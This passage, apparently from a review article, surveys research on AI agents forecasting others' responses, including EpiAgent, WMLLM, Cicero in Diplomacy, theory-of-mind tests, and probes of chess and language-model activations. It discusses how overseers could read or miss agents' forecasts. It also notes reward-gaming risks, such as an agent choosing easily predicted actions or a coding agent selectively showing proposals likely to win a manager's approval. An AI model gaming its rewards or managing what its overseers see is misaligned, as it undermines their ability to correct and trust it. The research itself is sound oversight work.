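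To isolate the benefit, the researchers compared EpiAgent with a version that wrote hypotheses but was trained only on its actions. As the seller in bargaining, EpiAgent earned an average reward of 0.321, compared with 0.204 for the other version. As the player who acts first in poker, it earned 0.091, compared with 0.031. In bargaining, 0 means a deal at the player's worst acceptable price and 1 means a deal at its target.

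They then replaced the hypothesis with either a random persona or the true persona, without changing the trained model. The table shows the average reward against one fixed type of opponent.

| Persona given to the model | Bargaining, as buyer | Bargaining, as seller | Poker, second to act | Poker, first to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own hypothesis | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
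| True persona | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Rewards rise with the quality of the hypothesis in all four roles, so the model's actions depend on what it has written. The evidence is weakest for the seller, where the model's own hypothesis beat a random one by only 0.023, less than the reported standard deviation of 0.031. The setting is also artificial, because the other participants were language models prompted to adopt one of only three or four personas. The model that wrote each hypothesis also judged how well that hypothesis predicted the reply, so the reward alone doesn't guarantee that "patient" means what a human reader would take it to mean. The researchers checked the hypotheses against the assigned personas, and accuracy improved over training.

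Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, have a language model predict the response of a grader. The main task is to design molecules. Before submitting a candidate, the model must write down the scores it expects from an automated evaluator, and each step then earns

reward = (1 − α) × score + α × (1 − prediction error)

where α sets the weight of prediction. An agent that searched with tools but made no predictions reached an average best score of 4.071. With predictions it reached 4.329, and the full system reached 4.385. The first gain is the larger one, and it involved no training at all, since both of those agents used the original model. The difference between 4.329 and 4.385 is smaller than the variation between runs. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, the score rose from 30.0 to 43.6.

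The evaluator is a fixed program, so it is much easier to predict than a person. Because the reward depends partly on prediction accuracy, an agent can gain by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. A coding agent trained this way might learn to bring its human manager a proposal only when it was sure how the manager would respond.

### What remains for an overseer

These forecasts can help someone supervising the agent only if the decoder that produces them is kept after training. Huang and colleagues note that the agent no longer needs the decoder by then, so a developer interested only in performance could delete it. Keeping it would take little computation, and its predictions are quite readable. In their plots for a pursuit game, the predicted movements of an agent's teammates shrank while the agent waited for information and lengthened once a message reported where the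 prey was. An overseer could compare such predictions with what the teammates did next.

But a retained forecast can be fairly accurate even if the policy doesn't use it. One of the baselines in the coin game had the same basic design as the first architecture of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, with an extra output for the partner's next move. It predicted that move correctly about half the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five actions. It still collected as many penalised coins as coins in its partner's colour. It may have been predicting something easy, such as a step toward a nearby coin, without learning which colour the partner wanted. Either way, an overseer who saw only the accuracy could not have told that the agent was disregarding its partner's goal.

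Such a side output therefore has the same weakness as a linear probe, and it can also go out of date. If developers keep training the policy without the prediction loss, the shared layers will change and the old output may no longer give accurate predictions from them. The forecast is more informative when the policy takes it as an input, as in Self Other-Modeling and EpiAgent, because an overseer can then replace the forecast and see whether the action changes.

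### Cicero

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, went further by using its forecasts of other players to plan its own moves. Players negotiate in private before they reveal their orders, and they are free to lie. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) could not rely on self-play alone because an earlier self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions had done poorly in games with several people.

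Cicero's forecast starts with a model that imitates human players. Given the board and the conversation so far, it estimates how likely each set of orders is. Imitation alone is brittle, and it can be misled by what people say, so the planner adjusts the estimate by assuming that each player *i* chooses a policy π that maximises

*u*(π) − λ × *D*(π, τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected value given what the others are predicted to do, τ is the imitation model's forecast, and *D* measures how far π departs from that forecast. This λ has a different role from the one in the auxiliary loss. The larger it is, the more the planner predicts that people will do what people usually do after such a conversation, rather than what benefits them. If a player promises to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, the *u* term lowers the predicted chance of a retreat, without Cicero needing a separate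 lie detector.

The planner repeats this calculation until the predictions for the players are consistent with one another. It then chooses something close to a pure best response to those predictions, taking the orders with the highest expected value but slightly favoring orders that fit what Cicero has said.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which Cicero, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. The researchers tested three different replies from England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, pulled back its own fleet and began to move its armies away from the coast. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack, kept its armies on the coast to defend and sent its fleet to attack Edinburgh. When England offered to leave if Cicero also gave up two positions, Cicero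 withdrew the fleet but kept its armies on the coast, because giving up those positions would have left it too exposed. In each case, a reader can follow the reasoning from England's message to Cicero's forecast to its orders.

The forecast also shaped what Cicero wrote. Its language model was given a planned move for Cicero and one for the recipient, and produced a message to match. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given information about the game but not the planned moves. Cicero chose the recipient's move from the likely options by picking the one that was best for Cicero. The messages therefore present a somewhat optimistic version of the forecast, and an overseer would do better to read the planner's probabilities.

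In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. These scores reflect both how accurately Cicero forecast other players' orders and how it valued positions, so they don't measure forecast accuracy alone. The forecasts could be scored separately, because players' orders become public every turn. But they covered only the current turn, and Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationship with another player later in the game.

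## How well do language models forecast what others will do?

Cicero's forecasts came from a predictor that Meta built for one game. Most agents based on language models have no such predictor and rely on what the model learned in general training and what it can infer from the interaction so far. Forecasts about people are hard to evaluate, because a person's action doesn't reveal what they believed or how close they came to acting differently. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, avoided this problem by testing language models against computer programs whose beliefs the researchers could read directly.

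### Opponents with readable beliefs

The game is a repeated form of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains a point when the choices match and loses one when they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Some opponents follow simple rules, such as "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. Others build a model of the player they face. The simplest estimates how often the player chooses 1, and the more advanced ones take into account that the player is also learning about them.

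In each round, the opponent's code gives both its belief about what the player will choose and the probability of its own next action. Xie and colleagues could therefore score a language model separately on its report of the belief, its forecast of the action and its payoff. Suppose the model is the seeker, and the opponent believes there is a 70% chance that the model will choose 1. The opponent wants to avoid a match, so it has, say, only a 25% chance of choosing 1. The model wants a match, so it should choose 0. As with the decision to merge, the best choice depends only on which side of the threshold the forecast falls, so the model would earn just as much if it forecast 45% instead of the correct 25%.

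Payoffs also depend on how easy the opponent is to exploit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 out of a possible 50 in one set of matches against an opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift. Against an opponent that models the player's own learning, it averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider. Tossing a coin each round would average 0, so the model was predictable enough to exploit. The smaller 3-billion-parameter version lost less in both roles.

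OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was poor at working out what its opponent believed. Xie and colleagues showed it recorded matches, without any description of the opponent, and asked for the opponent's belief at 216 points. Its answers were typically off by about 16 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.027), while a constant answer of 50% would have been off by about 11 (0.013). Asking for the belief as well as the action didn't reliably improve the action forecast. A predictor that the researchers trained on similar matches forecast actions with about a third of GPT-5.4's squared error, so the match histories did contain usable information.

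In 54 decisions from six matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it worked from its own report of the belief, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers gave it the true one. True beliefs also led to much better choices than beliefs from unrelated matches, so the improvement depended on the belief's content. Part of the task is easy once the belief is known, because in a game with two actions, the opponent's expectations nearly determine its move. But GPT-5.4 could also do harder calculations. With the opponent's exact rules in the prompt, it computed action probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. It was weaker at inferring from past moves what kind of opponent it faced and what that opponent now expected.

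Qwen2.5-7B had the same weakness even after training on opponents' true action probabilities. Its squared error was 0.012 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error on prompts without a description by about a third, compared with the same amount of training with the description always included, but forecasts for the simplest learning opponent got worse.

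Requiring a forecast before each move had mixed effects. In the structured format, the model names the opponent's strategy, predicts its next action and states the best reply before it chooses. Against the opponent that models the player's learning, this format raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider by 9.0 points per match, but the gain of 1.7 points as seeker could easily be chance. Against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The Qwen comparison is rougher because the two formats ran at different times with different prompts, and one version of the hider's instructions was ambiguous.

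A model may also fail to follow its own forecast. In separate matches, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B named the best reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. Training can fix this without making the forecasts accurate. One 7B model, trained with rewards for both accuracy and consistency, gave answers that followed from one another at least 99% of the time, yet its action forecasts were worse than a constant forecast of 50%. An overseer who checked only whether the agent's plan fitted its stated forecast would have missed the poor forecasts.

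### From beliefs to actions and back

GPT-5.4 was much better at predicting an action from a belief than at inferring a belief from past actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in a much older model. *Theory of mind* is the ability to predict and explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. The paper examined whether GPT-4o applied one coherent set of principles, whether or not they resembled human ones.

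In the first test, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o was told which fruit the character likes and what they believe is in each container, and had to predict which one they would open. Over all 243 combinations, its predictions matched those of a rule-based model of human reasoning more closely than those of simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

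The researchers then adapted each case in the fruit test to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about their genres. A forecaster that applied the same principles to both tests should give similar answers, but the correlation between the two sets of predictions was only 0.48. Some difference is reasonable, since an 85-minute wait may well be a bigger deterrent than a 50-step walk.

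That explanation doesn't apply to the third test, which stayed within one setting at a time. GPT-4o inferred the character's beliefs or desires from the character's actions. When the researchers gave those inferred states back to GPT-4o and had it predict the character's action, it didn't reliably predict the action the states were supposed to explain. So if someone had asked GPT-4o why it expected a manager to refuse, it might have given a reason that, according to its own predictions, would not lead to a refusal.

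Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024 on only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May of that year, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it can expose a contradiction even when nobody knows what the counterpart will do.

### Other people's moves in Diplomacy and on a market

Hide-and-seek has two possible moves, whereas a Diplomacy player may command a dozen units. Ni and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B predicted the exact Diplomacy board 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but 20.8% of the time when given only its own player's. Results differed widely by type of turn. In turns that involve only retreats or adding and removing units, the model was right every time with all the orders and 40.0% of the time with only its own player's. In movement turns, when units attack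 and support one another, the figures were 30.8% and 1.8%. Applying the player's own orders and assuming that the other players do nothing gives 1.9% in movement turns, and no model given only its own player's orders did better.

Even after training on 16 times as many examples, Qwen3-8B predicted only 1.9% of movement turns correctly when it didn't have the other players' orders, compared with 87.7% when it had everyone's orders.

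Predicting a whole board is hard because one misplaced unit makes the answer wrong. When asked to predict the other players' orders one by one, Qwen3-8B got 30.7% right, compared with 22.6% for always choosing a unit's most common order. DipNet, a program that learned from many more human games, got 45.9%, yet boards built from its orders were correct in only 0.1% of movement turns. The comparison with doing nothing therefore understates how well the fine-tuned models predict. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which had no fine-tuning, got only 20.7% of orders right, less than the common-order rule, so the strictness of the whole-board test explains less of its poor result.

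Reading the players' negotiations barely helped. In games where players could send messages, GPT-6-Sol predicted 8.9% of boards correctly without its player's messages and 11.1% with them. With the text of the messages blanked out, it still predicted 10.2% correctly.

Ni and colleagues ran the same comparison on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The model had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Hiding the other traders' orders lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 65.5% to 60.2%. One reason is that the agent had just placed a large order in three-quarters of the test cases, and that order could move the price. Seeing the other orders raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about one percentage point in those cases and by about 22 points when the agent placed no order. A model can therefore appear to anticipate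 others well when its own action largely determines the outcome.

### Plans that succeed only inside the model

An agent can test a plan before acting by having a language model predict each new board. Ni and colleagues tried this from 500 starting positions in Diplomacy, over ten turns, with DipNet controlling the opponents. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that count toward winning) as it had at the start. The researchers then replayed the agent's orders in the real rules engine, where the opponents could respond to the actual board.

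| Model predicting the boards | Orders it saw | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Everyone's | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | The agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | The agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When GPT-6-Sol saw only the agent's orders, at least half of the plans that succeeded inside it must have failed in the engine, even if every plan that worked in the engine had also worked inside the model. Some failures were unavoidable because the replayed orders couldn't change as the real board diverged from the predicted one. But an agent that played in the engine from the start, and could adapt, succeeded only 65.0% of the time, so the model's 83% success rate was too high even allowing for adaptation.

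Neither model overestimated by much when it had everyone's orders, so the excess optimism seems to come from how the models predicted their opponents would act. A model that can't tell where an attack will come from may predict no attack at all, which would make the predicted opponents too passive. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

In another experiment, considering more options made the optimism worse. The agent chose among as many as 32 sets of orders, using a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to predict the outcome of each. The predicted gain from the best-looking option grew with the number of options, but the real gain did not, because a larger set was more likely to include an option that the model overrated. A coding agent that drafts many versions of a request and sends the one with the highest predicted chance of approval would run the same risk.

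### Promises and past behaviour

People often say what they are going to do, and an agent has to decide how much weight to give what they say. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 42 students at a Chinese university who had each played a game with five AI agents. In each of six rounds, the student and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. Each earned 2 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other nothing. A student who planned to defect therefore had a reason to promise cooperation.

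Eight open-weight models, with 9 to 36 billion parameters, then predicted the students' choices in 1,008 rounds. Given only the players' earlier choices, the models scored a round of cooperation higher than one of defection 80% of the time. The figure was 70% with only the dialogue and 79% with both, so adding the dialogue to the earlier choices brought no detectable improvement.

The dialogue changed which rounds the models got wrong. In rounds where the student had announced a choice, seeing the conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% when the student kept their word, and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it. Overall accuracy in these rounds barely changed, from 73% to 74%. Students kept their word in 73% of these rounds, so always predicting the announced choice would have been right about as often as the models were.

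In 53 rounds, a student announced a choice that they hadn't yet made in that game. The models gave the student a 13% chance of following through when they didn't have the conversation, and 69% when they did. Students followed through 40% of the time, so the conversation moved the forecasts in the right direction but much too far.

The models also missed differences in how often the students cooperated with each of the five agents, which had different personalities. The students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one, while the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. Over all five agents, the average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, so the forecasts would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only the average.

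Zhang and colleagues corrected much of the excess trust by giving the models a list of what the student had announced in each earlier round and what the student then did. For the 53 unprecedented announcements, the prediction fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the actual rate. For students who had already broken their word, predicted cooperation fell from 60% to 40%, closer to the actual 29%. Giving the models the full earlier conversations instead lowered the two predictions only to 60% and 49%. The models could have worked out most of the list from those conversations and the results of each round, but the list put each announcement next to its outcome.

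### Which suggestions a user will accept

The merging agent has to predict approval, which is closer to what *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied. Nineteen computer scientists used an AI system that writes reports on the research literature. For each question, the system proposed ways to shape the report, such as adding a section on datasets, and the users ticked the ones they wanted. Over five weeks, they made 8,103 of these yes-or-no choices. They very rarely rejected a suggestion because they doubted the system could carry it out, so the choices mostly reflect what they wanted.

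Balepur and colleagues scored forecasts of these choices by macro-F1. The F1 score for rejections combines the share of predicted rejections that are correct with the share of actual rejections that the model predicts. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for acceptances. Users accepted 68% of the suggestions in the test set, so a model that always predicted acceptance would be right 68% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Random guessing scored 0.497. GPT-5 scored 0.614 when given 1,000 examples of choices by all the users, and 0.683 when given only the past choices of the user whose choice it was predicting.

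Other information about the user was less helpful. GPT-5 scored 0.603 with rules that users had written about their ideal system and 0.631 with rules it inferred from their past choices. As with the students' promises, past behavior was a better guide than people's own statements. When research papers that reflected a user's interests were added to their history, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.582.

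The same was true when the researchers used this information to generate new suggestions. Users accepted 85.7% of those based on their past choices, 74.1% of those based on their written rules and 68.2% of those based on the papers. But they accepted 81.7% of suggestions based on the question alone, so knowing a user's past choices added only a little.

Five months later, 18 of the users went back to four of their questions and chose again. On average, their new choices predicted their old ones about as well as GPT-5 did, with a macro-F1 of 0.672 compared with 0.664 for GPT-5 on the same questions. Some users had changed their purpose. One had originally wanted the report to define fall detection for its audience, but later rejected the suggestion because they already knew what a fall was. Self-agreement varied widely between users, from 0.434 to 0.945. Compared with self-agreement, GPT-5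 did worst on the users whose choices were most stable.

### What the errors have in common

The models were better at forecasting what a typical counterpart would do than what a particular one would do. Their forecasts were much better when they were given the specific fact they had failed to infer, such as the opponent's belief, the other players' orders or a list of broken promises. Some of these facts are easy to obtain, such as how a manager has responded to a company's past requests, but a rival won't reveal its orders in advance.

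Training models to be helpful may be part of the reason they mispredict people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. One model in each pair was trained only to predict text, and the other was also trained on human preferences. In games with several rounds, the text-only models predicted people better than their counterparts in nearly 10 comparisons for every 1 they lost. The preference-trained models did better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues conclude that preference training pushes forecasts toward what people should do in theory, and away from behaviour that depends on earlier rounds, such as retaliation.

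Preference training can't be the whole explanation. Ni and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on Diplomacy records, with no preference training. With the larger training set, it predicted boards about as badly as the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B when it couldn't see the other players' orders.

Several of these results might not hold for stronger models. The finding that GPT-4o was incoherent is the most doubtful, because the model is old. The eight models that over-trusted promises were fairly small and answered without reasoning. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of players talking before a game, and GPT-5 predicted the players' actions more accurately on average. But according to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 was much less accurate for players who defected than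 for those who cooperated, so a stronger model may still trust people too much. GPT-5.4 used reasoning when it reported its opponents' beliefs, but newer models might infer them better. Ni and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort, which may have worsened their results.

A stronger model can't remove all of the forecasting error, because some of it comes from the unpredictability of the people being forecast. Even a perfect forecaster could only assign probabilities to a Diplomacy player's orders. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend that agents plan for a range of possible responses rather than a single predicted one. Balepur and colleagues suggest that systems keep offering a choice to users whose wishes change with their purpose.

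## Can the expected response be read from inside the network?

A model that gives a poor answer about a counterpart may lack the information, or may have it and fail to report it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, researchers can investigate which is true by training a probe on its activations and comparing what the probe decodes with what the model states and does.

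### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some of the best early evidence that a network represents future moves comes from chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network reads a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. They asked whether it works out what will happen after its move or only recognises patterns in the current position.

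Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a much smaller network doesn't. In one, White moves a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook. They count each player's turn separately, so the knight move is first, the capture is second and the checkmate is third.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. A simple probe using these activations correctly identified the third move's destination square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned.

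Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the network relies on this information. They ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered version, in which a small change such as an extra pawn spoils the winning move. They then copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. If this lowers the probability the network gives the winning move, the original activations on that square held information needed to choose that move.

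Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%, compared with a fall from 50% to about 37% for the most influential unrelated square. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

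### The opponent's reply

The evidence is much weaker for the move in between, the opponent's reply, which is the one that matters for a plan that depends on a counterpart. Jenner and colleagues did not find that the squares of this reply were similarly important, and they suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter. They had kept only puzzles in which even the small network gave the reply a probability of at least 50%, since otherwise nobody could predict the third move without knowing the reply. Alternatively, the patching test may be unable to detect this kind of forecast, because missing the opponent's best reply would not make the network rate its own move lower.

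*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined moves further ahead and found traces of the network's own moves up to the seventh, though the probe's accuracy was low by then. The network also seemed to evaluate alternative lines. When it gave two first moves similar weight, disrupting the third move of one line often made it favour the other.

Cruz's probes also located the opponent's moves with high accuracy. But in every group of puzzles where the opponent's moves involved different squares from the network's own, patching the opponent's squares had no significant direct effect. Cruz suggests that the network may use the information indirectly. In one group of puzzles, the opponent's second reply was harder to decode than the move the network planned to play after it, so the network can represent its own plan more clearly than the response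 that the plan must work against.

A network can also find the winning line and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, because a probe could find the third move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved ones.

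About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safety, including limiting the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give those threats less weight, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution.

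The steering result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a general set of puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover answers the network had already found. It may have made the network favor bold moves, which are often the solutions to puzzles. Still, an overseer who decoded the winning line from the middle layers on a forgotten puzzle would have predicted the network's move incorrectly.

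### Decodable and used

Chess has no hidden information, but people act on beliefs that others can't see. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was one of the first studies to look for such beliefs inside language models. It used linear probes on models processing short stories, and the probes could decode whether a belief was true or false from a character's point of view. Changing the activations that represented these beliefs also changed how well the models answered questions about the beliefs.

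A model that can answer questions about a belief may still ignore it when it acts. A probe can also predict a response accurately when the model has formed no expectation about it. Suppose a coding agent's prompt names the manager, and some managers nearly always refuse. The activations will contain information about the name because the network has just read it. A probe trained on past approval decisions can learn which names go with refusals and predict them well, even if the agent never considers how the manager will react.

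### Three games with hidden information

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what language models encode, state and do. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B in three games whose hidden facts they knew.

In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and all past moves, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the model has to infer the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who doesn't know the word.

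The researchers trained probes to predict a hidden fact from the activations at the last point before the model chose its action. They also gave the model the same information and asked it for that fact directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tests: the opponent's strategy in the matrix games, the games' equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), the opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. In some cases, the model's answers were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

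The secret word was the exception, because an ordinary linear probe wouldn't work for it. The researchers instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. The model's stated answers were more accurate than this cruder method.

The comparison favours the probes because they learned from hundreds or thousands of games labelled with the correct answers, while the model had no such training and had to answer immediately. When Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the questions and let them reason first, the stated answers were much more accurate in nearly every test. Those models are also stronger in other ways, but part of the gap between the probes and the open models' stated answers may come from making the models answer without reasoning.

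### A control for the probe

A probe might itself compute the hidden fact from details of the game that the activations merely preserve. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, including the payoffs and every past move. If this predictor were as accurate as the probe, there would be little reason to think the model had inferred anything.

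For Llama in the matrix games, the raw-information predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did well above chance on both, which suggests that the model had done some of the necessary calculation. But the predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy. The share of past rounds in which the opponent played A is a good estimate of how often it will play A, and an overseer could calculate that without looking inside the network. The researchers did not run this control on the other two games or the other two models.

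The probes became less accurate when an inference took more steps. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the rate at which each of two possible opponent types plays A, and the model only had to compare these rates with the past moves. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type played differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each type would play. Accuracy then stayed about the same or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline.

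The models' choices didn't follow this pattern. In the hardest version, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easiest version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and payoffs, without working out the opponent's type. So if a probe fails to find a belief about a counterpart, that is weak evidence that the model will respond badly to that counterpart.

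### How beliefs change with new evidence

When the prompt states how each type of opponent behaves, the laws of probability determine how much each new move should change the probability the model assigns to each type. Suppose type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63. If the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of type 2 should rise by a factor of 0.63 / 0.28, or 2.25. A model that had assigned the two types equal probability should now assign type 2 a probability of about 69%.

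This is Bayes' rule, which in logarithms becomes

log [*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z*′)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*′)] = log [π(*a* | *z*) / π(*a* | *z*′)]

Here *b*ₜ(*z*) is the probability that the model gives to type *z* after round *t*, and π(*a* | *z*) is the probability that type *z* plays the observed action *a*. The left side is the change in belief, and the right side is the strength of the evidence. The right side doesn't depend on the round, so an A in round 15 should count as much as an A in round 1.

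Sobotka and colleagues calculated the left side from the probes and from the models' stated answers, then measured how well each correlated with the right side. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, and Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount. The correlation for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's internal beliefs were still moving in the right direction, but by too little.

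The results for poker and The Chameleon depend on a rougher standard than those for the matrix games. Nobody can state exactly how likely a player with a given card is to bet, so the researchers used the probabilities that the opposing language model assigned to each action. If the same weakness appears in other settings, a coding agent might be slow to notice that a manager had started to reject more of its changes.

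A probe trained on Llama's activations after 15 rounds of a matrix game learned to read the opponent's first and most recent moves faster than the moves in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between.

### The belief-action gap

Sobotka and colleagues tested how well the models used what they had inferred about their opponents. For 1,000 matrix games, they calculated the best response to each decoded belief about the opponent's strategy and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games for all three models. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and the best response to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

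The 95% figure includes gains of any size, so the size of Llama's shortfall is more informative. Much of that shortfall may have little to do with forecasting. In the researchers' sample prompt, the model earns 4.2 or 4.4 points if it plays A and 9.6 or 7.9 if it plays B, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Because the payoffs were random, about half of such games have one action that is better against both of the opponent's moves. In those games, the best action doesn't depend on what the model expects the opponent to do, so a model that chooses the other action has made a mistake about the payoffs.

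A bias toward the letter A explains some of the bad choices. When the best response to Llama's internal belief was A, the model often gave it a probability above 90%. When the best response was B, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. The model still favoured A when the researchers listed B first in the prompt, so the bias came from the letter itself rather than its order in the prompt. This error is awkward for an overseer because better information about the counterpart would not correct it.

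Information about the opponent seems to persist until the model decides. In the matrix games, probes could still decode the opponent's strategy and type in the later layers, where the model forms its choice. In Llama, probe accuracy for the opponent's type jumped at around layer 30, shortly before the model's own next action became easier to predict. One would expect this order if the belief informed the action, but the order doesn't prove that it did.

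Steering is a more direct test. Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations so that the model would, for example, expect the opponent to play A more often. They checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made against an opponent who actually played that way. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it was close to 50%. Steering toward a secret word in The Chameleon also did no better than chance, but that test used the same crude method that had failed to read the word accurately.

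These results have at least two possible explanations. A model may form an accurate belief but translate it badly into an action, or its choice may depend on a richer representation that the probe's direction only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a belief-action gap, because in either case the model had usable information and didn't fully use it. The distinction still matters to anyone trying to correct an agent by steering it, because under the second explanation they would be adjusting the wrong thing.

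A simpler remedy is to write the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal and reduced the bias toward A, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4, by contrast, chose well in hide-and-seek when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs, so weaker models may partly explain the poor results here.

The gap seems smaller in newer models. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't read the activations of GPT-5.4 mini, so they calculated best responses to its stated beliefs. These would have earned more than the model's own play in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Real decisions usually offer more than three options, and it is unclear how fast the gap grows as options are added.

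### Beliefs during reasoning

The open models in these games had to answer immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked how a model's view of its opponent changed from one sentence of its reasoning to the next. The model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

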